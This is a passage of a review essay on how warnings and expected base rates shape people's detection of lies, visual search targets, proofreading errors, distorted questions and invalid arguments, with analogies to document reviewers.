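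The group with correct information also had the highest d', which does not quite fit the symmetrical trade that Kim and Levine's result would suggest. Street suggests that this group may have done better because its information was accurate. But his own measure of sensitivity did not differ significantly among the groups, so the higher d' may be due to chance. The differences in bias were much clearer.

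The share of truthful speakers that the students were told to expect affected their judgements before they had much other information. Averaged over the length of a statement, they leaned towards "truth" 43% of the time if they expected mostly lies, 53% if they expected an even split and 60% if they expected mostly truths. They became more likely to believe the speakers as the statements continued. By the final judgement, the figures were 48%, 55% and 72%, so students who expected four in five speakers to lie still believed almost half of them.

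The announced share seems to have influenced the students again when they had to decide. Street tried to predict their final answers from their leaning near the end of a statement, and found that adding the announced share improved the prediction. An evaluator might similarly read most of a report on its merits and then recall, when choosing a verdict, that most such reports are supposed to be bad.

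Expecting lies also didn't make the students confident about finding them. Those who expected mostly lies were about equally confident in their "lie" and "truth" answers, whereas the other two groups were more confident in their "truth" answers. Across all students, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.06).

Some students may not have believed the 20% figure, since it is hard to imagine a random set of travellers lying that often. The experiment also had no group that was told nothing about the share of liars, so it can show what happens when people expect more or fewer lies than they will meet, but not whether an accurate figure is better than none.

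### Does distrust make people worse than chance?

Stel and colleagues reported the more surprising result that distrustful people rated honest speakers as more deceptive than liars. They tried to induce distrust without mentioning it by having some participants squint while watching videos and others open their eyes wide. Their theory was that people associate narrowed eyes with distrust and that squinting makes them feel distrustful. In a pilot study with 24 people, those who squinted rated faces in photographs as less trustworthy, at 3.90 out of 7 compared with 4.64.

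In the first main experiment, 93 students each watched eight suspects deny stealing $100 from an envelope. Half of the suspects had taken the money. In the second, 54 students each watched one of four silent videos of someone who was lying or telling the truth about a film. The students rated how deceptive each speaker was, with 7 as the most deceptive.

| Experiment and instruction | Truth-tellers' average rating | Liars' average rating |
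|---|---|---|
| First, squint | 4.15 | 3.27 |
| First, open eyes wide | 3.27 | 4.22 |
| Second, squint | 5.31 | 3.19 |
| Second, open eyes wide | 2.89 | 3.05 |
| Second, no eye instruction | 3.63 | 3.86 |

Stel and colleagues propose that distrust makes people deliberate, and that deliberation makes them apply false beliefs about lying, such as that liars look away or blink more. In the second experiment, they asked students to explain their ratings. Students who squinted at a truth-teller gave an average of 1.75 false cues, compared with 0.75 for those who squinted at a liar. Statistically, the use of false cues explained only part of the effect of distrust.

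This account doesn't explain one odd result of the first experiment. People who squinted rated truth-tellers as more deceptive than the other group did, but rated liars as less deceptive, so the overall average was about 3.7 in both groups. Distrust should normally raise both ratings, or at least lower neither.

Levine agrees that distrust makes people worse at recognising honest messages, but doubts that false cues could have this effect. Blinking, posture and most of the other behaviours on the list are uninformative, so someone who relies on them should do about as well as someone who guesses. Only a cue that points strongly in the wrong direction could make them do much worse. In the second experiment, the gap between truth-tellers and liars was about two standard deviations in the wrong direction.

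Stel and van Dijk (2021) answer in *Response* that one cue does mislead people. People expect liars to move their hands more, but liars actually move them less. However, 15 of the 54 participants (27.8%) mentioned hand movements, and so few people using one subtle cue seem unlikely to have produced such a large gap. Stel and van Dijk accept that something they did not measure may also have contributed.

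Stel and van Dijk also distinguish distrust from suspicion. Suspicious people are uncertain about someone's motives, whereas distrustful people expect bad motives. All participants knew they would have to rate honesty, so the researchers regard them all as moderately suspicious and treat the distrust from squinting as an addition to that suspicion. On this view, the results don't contradict earlier studies of suspicion, because those studies never induced distrust. The distinction is reasonable, but it also means the earlier studies can't provide much support for the result.

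In a 2005 experiment, Levine and several colleagues trained people to use nonverbal cues. Levine cites it as evidence that teaching people to look for the wrong cues does not lower their accuracy below chance, while Stel and van Dijk cite it as an earlier case of below-chance accuracy.

Levine's other explanation is that the experiments used too few speakers. An honest person who seems shifty, or a liar who seems sincere, misleads nearly everyone. Levine, Daiku and Masip cite an estimate that accuracy varies about seven times as much between speakers as between judges. They also simulated thousands of small experiments by drawing judges and speakers at random from their data, and concluded that experiments with few speakers may produce results that other researchers can't replicate. In Bond and DePaulo's data, results appear to stabilise at around 4,000 judgements. Stel and colleagues had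 744 in their first experiment and 54 in their second.

Unusual speakers can't fully explain the first experiment, because both groups watched the same eight people. The group with wide eyes rated the liars as more deceptive, while the squinting group rated the truth-tellers as more deceptive. The two explanations might work together. Distrust could draw attention to behaviours that happen to be misleading in these eight videos. In that case, distrust did make people worse at judging these speakers but might make them better at judging another eight. Stel and van Dijk don't discuss the number of speakers in their reply, and settling the question would take an experiment with many more of them.

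The dispute matters less for practical warnings than the effect's size might suggest, because both sides agree that distrust makes people worse at recognizing truths. They disagree about whether distrust can make people systematically wrong. The evidence that it can comes from tests that used an eye-squinting instruction and twelve videos.

### Investigators, training and phishing

Police investigators tend to be suspicious even without a warning from an experimenter. Street notes that they generally expect the people they interview to lie, and cites Meissner and Kassin (2002), among others, for the finding that they disbelieve people more often than not. Meissner and Kassin call this an investigator bias. They found that training and experience made people more likely to answer "deceit" but no better at telling lies from truths.

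A low threshold for judging suspects guilty could be sensible if most of them lie. But an investigator who expects lies may treat an innocent person's nervousness as confirmation, and may never learn that the judgement was wrong. The laboratory comparison can't show which threshold is right for police, because that depends on how many suspects lie and on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

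Later research on training has been more encouraging. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, a meta-analysis, Hauch and colleagues found that training made people more accurate at judging lies but not truths. If it had only made them more suspicious, their accuracy on truths would have fallen. Instead, they caught more lies without raising more false alarms, like the sharper reviewer in the first section, who became better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. But lie-detection training commonly tells people what to look for, so this is better evidence for targeted instructions than for general warnings.

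Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) tested how people respond to phishing emails, which imitate messages from trusted senders to obtain passwords or other information. In one experiment, they warned only some participants about the share of emails that were phishing. They also compared two tasks, deciding whether an email was phishing and deciding what to do with it. Across the experimental conditions, participants acted cautiously but were still vulnerable because of their limited ability to recognise phishing.

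Asking people what they would do is useful because someone can be unsure whether an email is fraudulent and still decide not to click the link. Similarly, a reviewer can check a doubtful claim before relying on it, even without enough evidence to call it false. An experiment that records only "true" or "false" verdicts would miss this benefit of a warning.

### When people can check what they hear

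Most of the experiments above gave people little to check. Stel and colleagues' second set of videos had no sound, so participants could judge only how the speakers looked and moved. Street's students heard a description of a holiday but had no independent record of where the speaker had been. Bond and DePaulo found that people are better at judging lies they can hear than lies they can only see, which suggests that even a speaker's words and voice help somewhat.

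These are poor conditions for the careful thought that Levine recommends, which should help mainly when people have something to check. He points out that people outside the laboratory don't usually detect lies by watching for nervous behaviour. In *Automated Trust* (2026), he calls fact-checking the gold standard for deciding whether information is accurate.

This may partly explain why suspicion sometimes helped the couples in McCornack and Levine's experiment. People know things about a partner that they don't know about a stranger in a video, and suspicion might prompt them to use that knowledge. The experiment did not establish this explanation, and Levine later interpreted its results differently, after researchers began to separate accuracy on truths from accuracy on lies.

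The questions that interviewers ask can affect accuracy far more than a warning does. Levine (2023), in *Deception detection and question effects*, had 81 South Korean university students judge English-language interviews with Americans. Some types of question reduced accuracy to around 30%, while others raised it to as much as 65%. People can therefore do worse than chance without any distrust, if the interview itself gives a misleading impression. The students did not choose the questions, so the improvement came from the interviews they judged and not from greater suspicion.

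Someone who reviews written work can ask for evidence to check, such as a source, a calculation or a test result, which is the nearest equivalent of asking a better question. A warning may persuade them to examine the evidence. Without evidence, a warned reviewer still has to rely on how honest or competent the author seems, and the experiments on lying give little reason to expect that to work well.

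## Experiments on how often people expect to find a target

In visual search experiments, unlike most experiments on lying, the screen shows everything people need to answer correctly. People look through a series of displays for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a knife in an X-ray of a bag, and report whether each display contains one. Experimenters choose how many displays contain a target and what to tell people about that number, so they can change expectations without making the targets harder to see.

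In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites later studies that found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and abnormalities in medical images.

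### A stricter threshold for rare targets

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues had people look for guns and knives in simulated baggage X-rays. The miss rate rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu and colleagues report that the main change was in people's criterion, meaning they became less willing to call a doubtful object a weapon.

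In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011), fifteen people searched 300 bags for weapons at each of three levels of prevalence and learned after every answer whether they were right. They missed 15% of weapons when 6% of bags contained one, 6% when half did and 2% when 94% did. Sensitivity (d') was 3.6 at both the lowest and highest prevalence, while the response criterion (c) fell from 0.6 to −0.3. People took an average of 1.2 seconds to decide that a bag was safe at the lowest prevalence and 2.7 seconds at the highest.

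Nobody told these people how common the weapons were, but they estimated it accurately afterwards, averaging 7% for the 6% condition and 92% for the 94% condition. Their thresholds still moved less than is optimal under the signal detection formula. With a d' of 3.6 and equally bad errors, the best c is about 0.76 when 6% of bags contain a weapon and −0.76 when 94% do. The values people used would be best if about 10% and 75% of bags contained one. They may have thought that missing a weapon was worse than raising a false alarm, which would explain why they were lenient when weapons were rare. But that belief should also have made them readier to report weapons when weapons were common, and they were less ready than was optimal.

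In the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, and larger gaps in prevalence produced larger shifts. The true average may be somewhat lower, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible results had enough data to include.

### A difference of one sentence

In most of these experiments, people who expected fewer targets were also shown fewer. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) changed the expectation but kept the displays the same. Each display had 25 small shapes. One or two were Ts, which were the targets, and the rest were similar shapes with the crossbar off-centre. Half of the targets were dark and easy to spot, and half were pale grey, like most of the other shapes. Students had up to 15 seconds per display to click on every target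 they found, and pressed the space bar when they had finished.

The experimenters told 39 students that each display would have "0, 1, or 2 targets" and told another 45 that it would have "1 or 2 targets". Every display had at least one target, so only the second group had accurate information. All the students received feedback on 12 practice displays. They then searched 297 more, in nine blocks, with no feedback except a warning when they ran out of time.

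The table shows the averages for displays with a single target.

| Measure | Told "0, 1, or 2" | Told "1 or 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets found | 70.3% | 82.6% |
| Easy targets found | 91.0% | 94.5% |
| Displays with a hard target in which students clicked on a wrong shape | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Search time when students missed a hard target | 9.4 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Time to click on a hard target | 5.4 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

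Students who knew that every display had a target seldom gave up. Of these 45 students, 31 missed hard targets only when time ran out, compared with 1 of the 39 students who thought some displays might be empty. The search times count a timeout as 15 seconds, so the difference in search times between the groups might have been larger without the limit.

Cox and colleagues conclude that the instruction changed the quitting threshold and possibly the criterion as well. They could not calculate d' because every display had a target. A rough substitute is to treat the share of displays with a wrong click as the false-alarm rate. For hard targets, this gives a d' of 2.4 and a c of about 0.66 for students told "0, 1, or 2", and a d' of 2.5 and a c of about 0.32 for those told "1 or 2". By this measure, telling students "1 or 2" mostly made them readier to click. It could increase false alarms much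 more than this estimate suggests, because a student who is sure that a target exists might click on something in an empty display just to have an answer, and the experiment had no empty displays.

The groups differed from the start, and the gap did not shrink significantly over the nine blocks. Cox and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, since people who stop early find fewer targets and so have no reason to change their expectations. The averages suggest that students told "0, 1, or 2" found no target in about 14% of displays, compared with about 8% for the others. The first group could easily have mistaken those displays for the empty ones they had been led to expect.

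The experimenters tested everyone in the "0, 1, or 2" group first, in January 2019, and then everyone in the "1 or 2" group, rather than assigning students to the two instructions at random. Earlier research on the same pool of students found that those who took part early in a semester searched more accurately, so the order, if it mattered, probably worked against the result.

The results for displays with two targets also make it less likely that the second group was simply more diligent. Both groups found about 65% of the hard targets in these displays, and they found both targets in 56% and 53% of the displays, respectively. The instructions differed only on whether a display could be empty, and students who had found one target already knew that theirs wasn't. If checking a document works similarly, telling an evaluator that it contains a mistake may help them find one mistake but not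 a second.

### When experience outweighs instructions

Other experiments suggest that what experimenters tell people matters less than how often those people have encountered a target. Lau and Huang argued this in *The prevalence effect is determined by past experience, not future prospects* (2010). They told people that one background colour meant a 50% chance of a target and another meant a 10% chance. According to Ishibashi and colleagues, the colours affected how long people searched before reporting no target, but misses depended on how common targets were overall, even in two experiments where the colours were always accurate.

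Ishibashi and colleagues then tried a similar method with the simulated bags. A symbol before each bag indicated the chance that it contained a weapon. When 20% of all bags had a weapon, for example, one symbol meant a 50% chance and the other meant 6%. People gave up sooner after the 6% symbol, so they used the information. But after symbols that meant the same 50% chance, they searched longer when weapons were common overall than when half of the bags had one. The symbols had no reliable effect on misses.

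This is fairly weak evidence about misses, because each of the 15 participants saw only about 12 weapons after the 6% symbol. They also had to learn from practice what the symbols meant, so the experiment compares a long-run frequency with a recently learned signal, which may be harder to use than a plain sentence.

Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024), in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect*, note that the low prevalence effect persisted in the 2007 baggage research even when the experimenters explicitly warned people about it. They tried an indirect method. Between searches, participants attended to either a large number or a smaller one and judged whether it was odd or even. Attending to the smaller number made people look at more places in the search displays, but the gap in hits between rare and common targets remained.

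Wolfe's team had more success when they changed people's experience. In two of the 2007 experiments, people searched long runs of displays in which only 1% had a target, interrupted by occasional bursts in which half did. The bursts had almost no effect on later searches when people received feedback throughout, but people who received feedback only during the bursts missed significantly fewer of the rare targets afterwards. Cox and colleagues suggest that these people kept the expectation they had formed during the bursts because they got no later feedback showing that targets had become rare again.

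Caruso and colleagues describe the benefit as a more lenient criterion that lasted into the later searches, so the bursts probably added false alarms as well as hits. Someone using this method with reviewers could give them a batch full of planted errors, with the answers, before their ordinary work, but would need to check how often the reviewers then objected to sound work.

People can also keep an expectation from training after being told, accurately, that it is out of date. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026), 48 students played firefighters in a virtual building. They had to remove explosive cylinders from among harmless ones of slightly different widths. Half trained with an average of two explosive cylinders per search and half with an average of six. The experimenters then told them correctly whether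 the next searches would have a similar number, "a lot more" or "far fewer", and gave no further feedback on their performance.

Students who trained with six explosive cylinders and then searched for two removed more harmless cylinders than students who had two throughout. Both groups missed similarly few explosive ones. The instruction did not cancel the effect of training, but Tai and colleagues had only 12 students in each group and no group without an instruction, so they couldn't measure how much it helped. The instruction's phrase "far fewer" was also vague, and students lost little except time when they removed a harmless cylinder.

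Experience could strongly affect search because people learn how often to expect a target, or because seeing a target repeatedly makes it easier to recognise. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, tried to separate the two explanations. Sixteen people searched displays that alternated between a 95% and a 5% chance of containing a T. In one condition, the T was always the same colour, so seeing it often in the 95% displays should also have made it easier to recognise in the 5% displays. In the other condition, the T in the 5% displays was a different colour, so people rarely saw a T of that colour.

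Eye-tracking showed that people sometimes looked straight at a rare target and still answered that it was absent. When the rare T had its own colour, the odds that people would report a T they had looked at were about an eighth of the odds in the 95% displays. When both Ts were the same colour, they were a little over a third of the odds in the 95% displays. Repetition therefore explains part of the effect, but expectation matters too. People were no slower to look at the rare T, so Godwin and colleagues attribute the expectation effect to recognising a target rather than locating it.

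These results make it puzzling that a single sentence had such a lasting effect in *Great expectations*. The lack of feedback must partly explain it, since feedback would have shown the students that no display was empty. But it can't fully explain it, because stated frequencies had no effect on misses in Lau and Huang's work, which Cox and colleagues cite as an example of research without feedback.

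A more important difference may be that the words "1 or 2 targets" rule out the possibility that there are none, so a person who has found nothing knows they have missed something. Someone told that the chance of a target is 50% instead of 10% can still reasonably decide that nothing is there. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their instruction may have worked in this all-or-nothing way. They had begun experiments with graded expectations when the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted them, and their preliminary data suggested that expectations might vary by degree with how many targets people find.

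### Misses that people notice too late

Some people who miss a rare target realise it a moment later. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed that much of the low-prevalence effect comes from hasty responses. After hundreds of displays without a target, a person gets used to pressing the "absent" key and may press it before they can react to a target.

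Twenty people looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among pictures of toys, food, clothing and birds. Nobody received feedback, but ten could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer. Before each set of 200 displays, the experimenters announced whether targets would be common or rare. They also warned everyone that tools would generally be very rare and told them to resist answering "absent" automatically.

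| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, correction key, before corrections | Missed, correction key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The warning did not prevent the effect. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning might have reduced the effect, but 31% is close to the 30% that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had found at a lower prevalence. Asking people to resist the "absent" key should make them more careful, but the warning also told them that tools are very rare, which gives them a good reason to press it.

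The correction key removed most of the extra misses and added almost no false alarms, which stayed below 1% throughout. People used it almost entirely to reverse misses. Even those without the key slowed down by an average of 161 milliseconds after missing a rare tool, compared with the display just before it, although nothing on the screen indicated a mistake. Fleck and Mitroff take this slowing as a sign that people knew they had made an error.

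Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009). They used a search much like the 2007 baggage task, and their results suggest that the correction key works best when a target is obvious once someone has seen it. A hammer among birds and toys is hard to mistake for anything else, but a person who mistakes a knife in a crowded bag for something harmless has no reason to reverse their answer. Godwin and colleagues similarly cite evidence that the effect remains when experimenters control for the habit of pressing one key.

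Slowing people down does not solve the problem either. Wolfe's team gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly, but miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff object that people may have spent the extra time waiting to start their search, or watching their speed. Even so, if hasty key presses caused most misses in the baggage task, slower answers should have helped more than they did.

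Document reviewers take minutes over a decision, not a second or two, so they are unlikely to miss an error through a slip of the finger. Being able to go back could still help if they begin to doubt their decision on one document only while reading the next. Fleck and Mitroff's results suggest that such second thoughts are worth recording, at least for errors that are obvious once noticed.

### How feedback can reverse the effect

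The low-prevalence effect makes people stricter about what counts as a target. In *Prevalence-induced concept change*, Levari and colleagues (2018) found that people instead called more ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rarer. Lyu and colleagues traced the difference to feedback, which made people stricter in the same task.

In a second experiment with 48 people, Lyu and colleagues replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Participants learned to call the rounded ones "Boubas", which then became rarer. With feedback, people again became stricter. Without feedback, they became more lenient unless they had already done the version with feedback, in which case they kept the strict standard they had learned. Expectations formed with feedback also persisted after it stopped in the baggage bursts, but in that case they made people more lenient.

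The experiments with dots and shapes involve no searching, because the items appear one at a time. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested the same idea by having people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, and they gave up searching sooner. Another 98 people received no feedback. When targets were rare, they made more false alarms, but their misses and search times did not reliably change.

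Cox interprets the extra false alarms as a more lenient criterion, perhaps because people begin to suspect that they are missing targets. But a more lenient criterion alone should also have reduced misses, and misses did not reliably fall. People may have reported more doubtful shapes as targets without finding more of the real ones, which would mean a small loss of sensitivity. Cox's conference abstract doesn't give the rates needed to check this.

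Among the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger in those that gave feedback after every trial than in those that gave none. They also mention recent experiments on road hazards in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. People without feedback were more lenient than those with it, but they did not widen their idea of a hazard. Feedback that summarized each block of trials made no reliable difference, though all six results of that kind came from a single publication.

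Fleck and Mitroff's experiment is an apparent exception, because it produced a strong effect without feedback. But its participants knew from announcements whether targets would be common or rare. Feedback may matter mainly because it convinces people that targets are rare, and a credible announcement might do the same. This would also explain why false feedback can help. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told people that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. The participants became more willing to report a target and found more rare targets, because they believed that targets were more common than they were.

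Many reviewers never find out whether their judgements were right. If they behave like the people in Cox's second experiment, a long run of good work might lead them to object to more good work without catching more of the few real flaws. Reviewers who see the correct answer after every item might instead learn how rare flaws are and start letting them through.

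## Experiments on finding errors in texts and arguments

People doing a visual search know what the target looks like before they begin, but readers can rarely recognize errors in prose by appearance alone. For example, "trial" is a correctly spelled word but is wrong in a sentence about runners training on a trail, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Readers find such errors by comparing the text with what they know about the language, the subject or the rules of logic. Readers who are told to make that comparison may still be unable to make it reliably.

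### Reading for meaning and reading for mistakes

Someone who reads for meaning can ignore an error as long as the sense is clear. Researchers can use eye-tracking to measure how the same person's reading changes when they start checking for errors. Readers normally spend longer on rare words than on common ones, and longer on words that are unexpected in context. If checking changes either delay in error-free sentences, it has changed how people read.

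Kaakinen and Hyona (2010), in *Task Effects on Eye Movements During Reading*, recorded the eye movements of 37 people who read Finnish sentences for comprehension and then proofread for misspellings. When reading for comprehension, people looked at rare long words for 81 milliseconds longer than common long words. When they proofread, the difference was 141 milliseconds. For short words, the difference rose from 30 to 79 milliseconds.

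These readers may have been more careful about everything or adjusted to the particular errors they expected. Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, tried to separate the two possibilities. In each of two experiments, 48 people read 90 English sentences for comprehension and then proofread another 90, a third of which contained a word with two letters swapped. In the first experiment, the swap always produced a non-word, such as "trcak" for "track". In the second, it produced a real but wrong word, such as "trial" for "trail", and the experimenters told people to look for misspellings "that spell check cannot catch".

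The table shows how much extra time, including any rereading, people spent on certain words in sentences without errors. For example, "roses" is unexpected in a sentence about what a gardener pulled up, where most people expect "weeds".

| Task | Extra time on a rare word | Extra time on an unexpected word |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, reading for meaning | 16 ms | 22 ms |
| First experiment, looking for non-words | 51 ms | 17 ms |
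| Second experiment, reading for meaning | 8 ms | 21 ms |
| Second experiment, looking for wrong words | 63 ms | 75 ms |

People looking for non-words slowed down on rare words but paid no more attention than usual to whether a word fitted its sentence. People looking for wrong words also slowed down on rare words, and they paid more attention to fit. Most of the extra time they spent on unexpected words went to rereading them, perhaps because they wanted to see the rest of the sentence before deciding.

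Looking for wrong words was harder and much slower than looking for non-words. Reading speed fell by about 9% in the first experiment, from 327 to 299 words a minute, and by about a quarter in the second, from 304 to 226. People still caught fewer of the wrong words (81%, compared with 89% of the non-words), and their sensitivity (d') was lower, at 2.5 compared with 3.1. They wrongly flagged only 2% of error-free sentences in the first experiment and 3–4% in the second.

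Reading and proofreading differed in more than the instruction. The proofreading sentences included real errors, they always came second, and people saw "INCORRECT!" for three seconds after every wrong answer. People could have learned what to look for from the errors and feedback as well as from the instructions. Neither experiment mixed the two kinds of error, so we don't know how many wrong words someone would miss while looking for non-words. The eye movements suggest that it could be a lot, since that person would be giving no extra attention to meaning.

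Even narrower instructions can reduce attention to meaning. Schotter and colleagues cite an experiment by Rayner and Raney in which readers spent 53 milliseconds longer on rare words than on common ones when reading for comprehension, but only 1 millisecond longer when searching a passage for a particular word. When searching, they were probably matching the word's appearance without taking in the rest of the passage. Checking for spelling also differs from reading with more care. *One page of text*, an eye-tracking study of whole pages, found that spell checking was slower and more uniform than regular reading, whereas thorough reading was less uniform.

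### Moses and the ark

Proofreaders in these experiments did well partly because anyone who knew English could see the errors. Factual errors are harder to notice, even for people who know the facts. In the standard demonstration, experimenters ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People usually answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion and describe such questions as distorted.

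*From Words to Meaning* (Erickson and Mattson, 1981) first demonstrated the Moses illusion, in which people answer a question without noticing an error in it. Erickson and Mattson told participants beforehand that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable. Participants still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, excluding those whose facts they didn't know, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). A psychologist's article in The Conversation reports 80% for the question about Moses and adds that participants had seen an example of a faulty question.

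People who fall for the Moses illusion don't seem to have skipped the word "Moses". In *Locus of the Moses Illusion* (1991), Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time and found that people spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they failed to object to it. Studying the relevant facts beforehand made people quicker and more knowledgeable but no better at noticing distortions. They also weren't noticing the errors and politely ignoring them, because people told to ignore distortions were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to report them. If everyone had noticed the errors, ignoring them should have taken an extra step.

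Reder and Kusbit concluded that people accept a partial match between a question and what they remember. People accept Moses in place of Noah because both are old men in the Bible with a story about water, but they don't accept Nixon. Partial matching is useful in conversation, where speakers often misname things, but it means that a reader can miss an error even after being warned and despite knowing the correct fact.

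Almost all of these experiments warned every participant, so they show how many errors people miss after a warning, but not how many more they catch because of it. What the instructions emphasize does seem to matter. Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) tabulates past experiments, including a 1997 Dutch study by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans. People in that study overlooked 33% of distortions when the instructions balanced speed and accuracy, and 18% when the instructions stressed accuracy. The table gives no false-alarm rates for that comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from people objecting more often to everything.

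### What helps people notice a distorted question

Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, measured false alarms. They asked students equal numbers of sound and distorted questions and tried several ways to make the distortions easier to detect. In one experiment, 26 students had to answer the sound questions and say "can't say" to the distorted ones, while another 26 only had to decide whether each question was distorted. In another, they used capitals for the word that might be wrong. In a third, some distorted questions followed a question about a fact that distinguished the wrong person from the right one, such as which sea Moses parted.

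The results below cover only questions based on facts the students turned out to know. The values of d' and c are calculated from the group averages.

| Condition | Distorted questions caught | Sound questions called distorted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering and checking | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Only checking | 62% | 11% | 1.53 | 0.46 |
| Key word in ordinary type | 53% | 4% | 1.83 | 0.84 |
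| Key word in capitals | 66% | 6% | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| After an unrelated question | 47% | 4% | 1.68 | 0.91 |
| After a question about a distinguishing feature | 59% | 3% | 2.11 | 0.83 |

Students who only had to check for distortions caught far more of them and took longer to do so, but Kamas and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity. These students caught more mainly because they had a lower criterion for reporting a distortion. This result weakens the case that giving evaluators a single job makes them more perceptive.

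Capitals both raised sensitivity and lowered the criterion, though the gain in sensitivity is less certain than the shift in criterion. In an earlier version with 40 students, capitals raised the share of distortions caught from 48% to 62% and false alarms from 4% to 9%. Sensitivity improved significantly on the measure Kamas and colleagues calculated for each student, but d' calculated from the group averages stays at about 1.7. Even with the wrong word in capitals, students in the two versions answered about a quarter of the distorted questions as if they were sound.

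Only the questions about distinguishing features improved sensitivity without a significant change in the criterion. Students didn't realise that these questions had a special purpose, so they had no reason to become more suspicious. Thinking about the Red Sea presumably made it easier to see that Moses didn't belong on the ark. A targeted instruction might therefore work better if it reminds evaluators how the correct detail differs from the wrong one, instead of only telling them where to look. But whoever writes such an instruction has to anticipate the error, which the experimenters could do because they had inserted it themselves.

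Paying people to be careful made little difference. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 315 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and every question included "can't say" as an option. Some students gained €0.30 for each correct answer and lost €0.30 for each wrong one. They chose "can't say" for 45% of distorted questions, compared with 40% among students without this incentive. Both groups chose it for 11% of sound questions. Illusory answers fell from 48% to 40%, a small but statistically significant trend across the levels of payment. Correct answers overall did not rise significantly.

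In *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (2008), Song and Schwarz found that when questions were printed in a hard-to-read font, people noticed more distortions but answered fewer undistorted questions correctly. They suggest that difficult print makes people rely less on the first answer that comes to mind, which helps only when that answer is wrong.

Expertise also helps people catch errors, but experts still miss some. Cantor and Marsh (2017) had graduate students in biology and history monitor questions from both subjects for errors. Each group did better in its own field, but biologists still tried to answer questions such as how many atoms of oxygen accompany the two atoms of "helium" in water.

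People also miss errors in longer texts. The article in The Conversation describes experiments in which people read stories containing false statements, such as that Saturn is the largest planet. Readers who judged every sentence for errors caught about 30% of the false statements, although they should have known enough to catch at least 70%. Presenting the stories more slowly didn't help. Printing the critical information in red and asking readers to pay particular attention to it made them more likely to repeat the false statements later. The instruction didn't mention that the information might be wrong, and readers seem to have studied it as something to learn.

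### Instructions to judge the logic

Readers may also accept a bad argument because they agree with its conclusion. For example, someone might argue that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for the tendency to judge an argument by its conclusion. It resembles confirmation bias, but it affects how readers judge an argument rather than how they look for evidence.

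*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports three experiments in which both logic and belief substantially affected which arguments people accepted. Belief had a larger effect when the argument was invalid, so people were better at telling valid from invalid arguments when they found the conclusion hard to believe, at least judging by how many of each they accepted.

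One explanation of belief bias is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they don't believe it. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, 1992) calls this selective scrutiny. On this view, an implausible conclusion acts much like a warning to check the logic. Another explanation is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, in which case a clearer instruction should help.

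Evidence that instructions to reason logically reduce belief bias is mixed. *Debiasing by instruction* (Evans and colleagues, 1994) tried to replicate an earlier finding that instructions stressing logical necessity reduced the bias. In its first experiment, people given such instructions still accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Across its three experiments, instructions had at best a partial effect. In *Necessity, possibility and belief* (2001), people tended to reject unbelievable conclusions whether they were asked what must follow or only what could follow.

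People may fail in these ways even when they notice the logic. *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction* reports five experiments in which people were told to judge conclusions either by their validity or by their believability. Validity influenced judgements of believability more than believability influenced judgements of validity. People seem to register something about the logic even when nobody asks them to, so part of the difficulty may be keeping the two judgements apart. An evaluator who has to give an essay a single score has even less opportunity to separate them.

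### Other people's arguments

Telling people who wrote an argument can change how strictly they judge it. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people solve reasoning problems and explain their answers. Participants later evaluated what they took to be other people's answers to the same problems, along with the explanations. In one case, the explanation was their own, and the experimenters had attributed a different answer to them.

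Among people who didn't notice that an argument presented as a stranger's was their own, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected it. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been invalid. This suggests that people who think an argument is someone else's are better at telling whether it's good, and not only more willing to object.

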